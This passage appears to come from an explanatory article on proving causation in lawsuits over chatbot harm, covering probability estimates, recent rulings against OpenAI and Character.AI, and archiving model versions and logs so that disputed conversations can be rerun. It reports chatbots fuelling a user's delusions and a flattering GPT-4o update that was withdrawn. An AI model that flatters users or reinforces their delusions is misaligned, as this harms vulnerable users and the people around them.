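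Rerunning a conversation can't show whether the user would have come to harm without the model's reply. Suppose there is a 91% chance that another model would have avoided a harmful reply, and a 40% chance that the user would not have come to harm without it. If the two are independent, the chance that another model would have prevented the harm is 0.91 × 0.40, or about 36%. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a plaintiff could prove that the model caused the reply but fail to prove that it caused the injury. Evidence about the second figure has to come from doctors, relatives and what the person wrote elsewhere.

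The main rulings so far have not decided causation:

- In a Florida case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a federal court let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed in May 2025. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq.
- In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide in favour of a related case in state court (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The Daily Journal reported one of his reasons, which was that the duty to warn depends on the risks a company knew about, and these may differ for self-harm and harm to others.
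- That month a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked. His ex-girlfriend says ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order was meant to prevent further harm while the case continued.

Eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Population rates may be more useful in these cases, because a state that accuses a company of misleading the public about safety doesn't have to explain one person's conversation.

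### What nobody can rerun after a model is withdrawn

*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the coordinated litigation could last for years. Companies replace their models much faster than that. If the developer has deleted the original model, the investigator can still mark who introduced each idea and give the conversation to other models, but cannot calculate either share, the 34 in 50 or the 5 in 50. The disputed reply is then the only record of how the original model behaved at that point in the conversation, and people noticed it because it was bad.

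A later version of the model is a poor substitute for the original, even under the same product name. For example, the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 would give misleading results for a conversation from the week before. A better fallback is to search the company's logs for similar messages that other users sent to the original version in the same period. This gives a rough rate of harmful outputs, though those users will have had different chat histories and saved memories.

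Companies could avoid the problem by archiving the weights of every version they release, including short-lived ones, along with the software that ran it. For each reply, they would also need to record the model version, settings, system prompt, retrieved memories, tool results and any action by a safety filter. Saving the random seed might let them reproduce the exact reply, although hardware differences can prevent this. Rerunning the conversation many times matters more than reproducing the exact reply, because it shows how often such a reply would occur.

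Keeping all of this for every user indefinitely would be a serious privacy risk. A company could instead store the shared parts once, such as the weights and dated system prompts, and preserve a user's own records when they report harm. Brooks offered OpenAI his full transcripts soon after the episode, when the version he had used would have been easiest to recover. OpenAI's support staff replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing its memories.

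Outsiders would also need access to the archived model. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has pointed out that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. A court could appoint a neutral expert to run the model on the company's computers, so that both sides get the results without the company handing over the weights.
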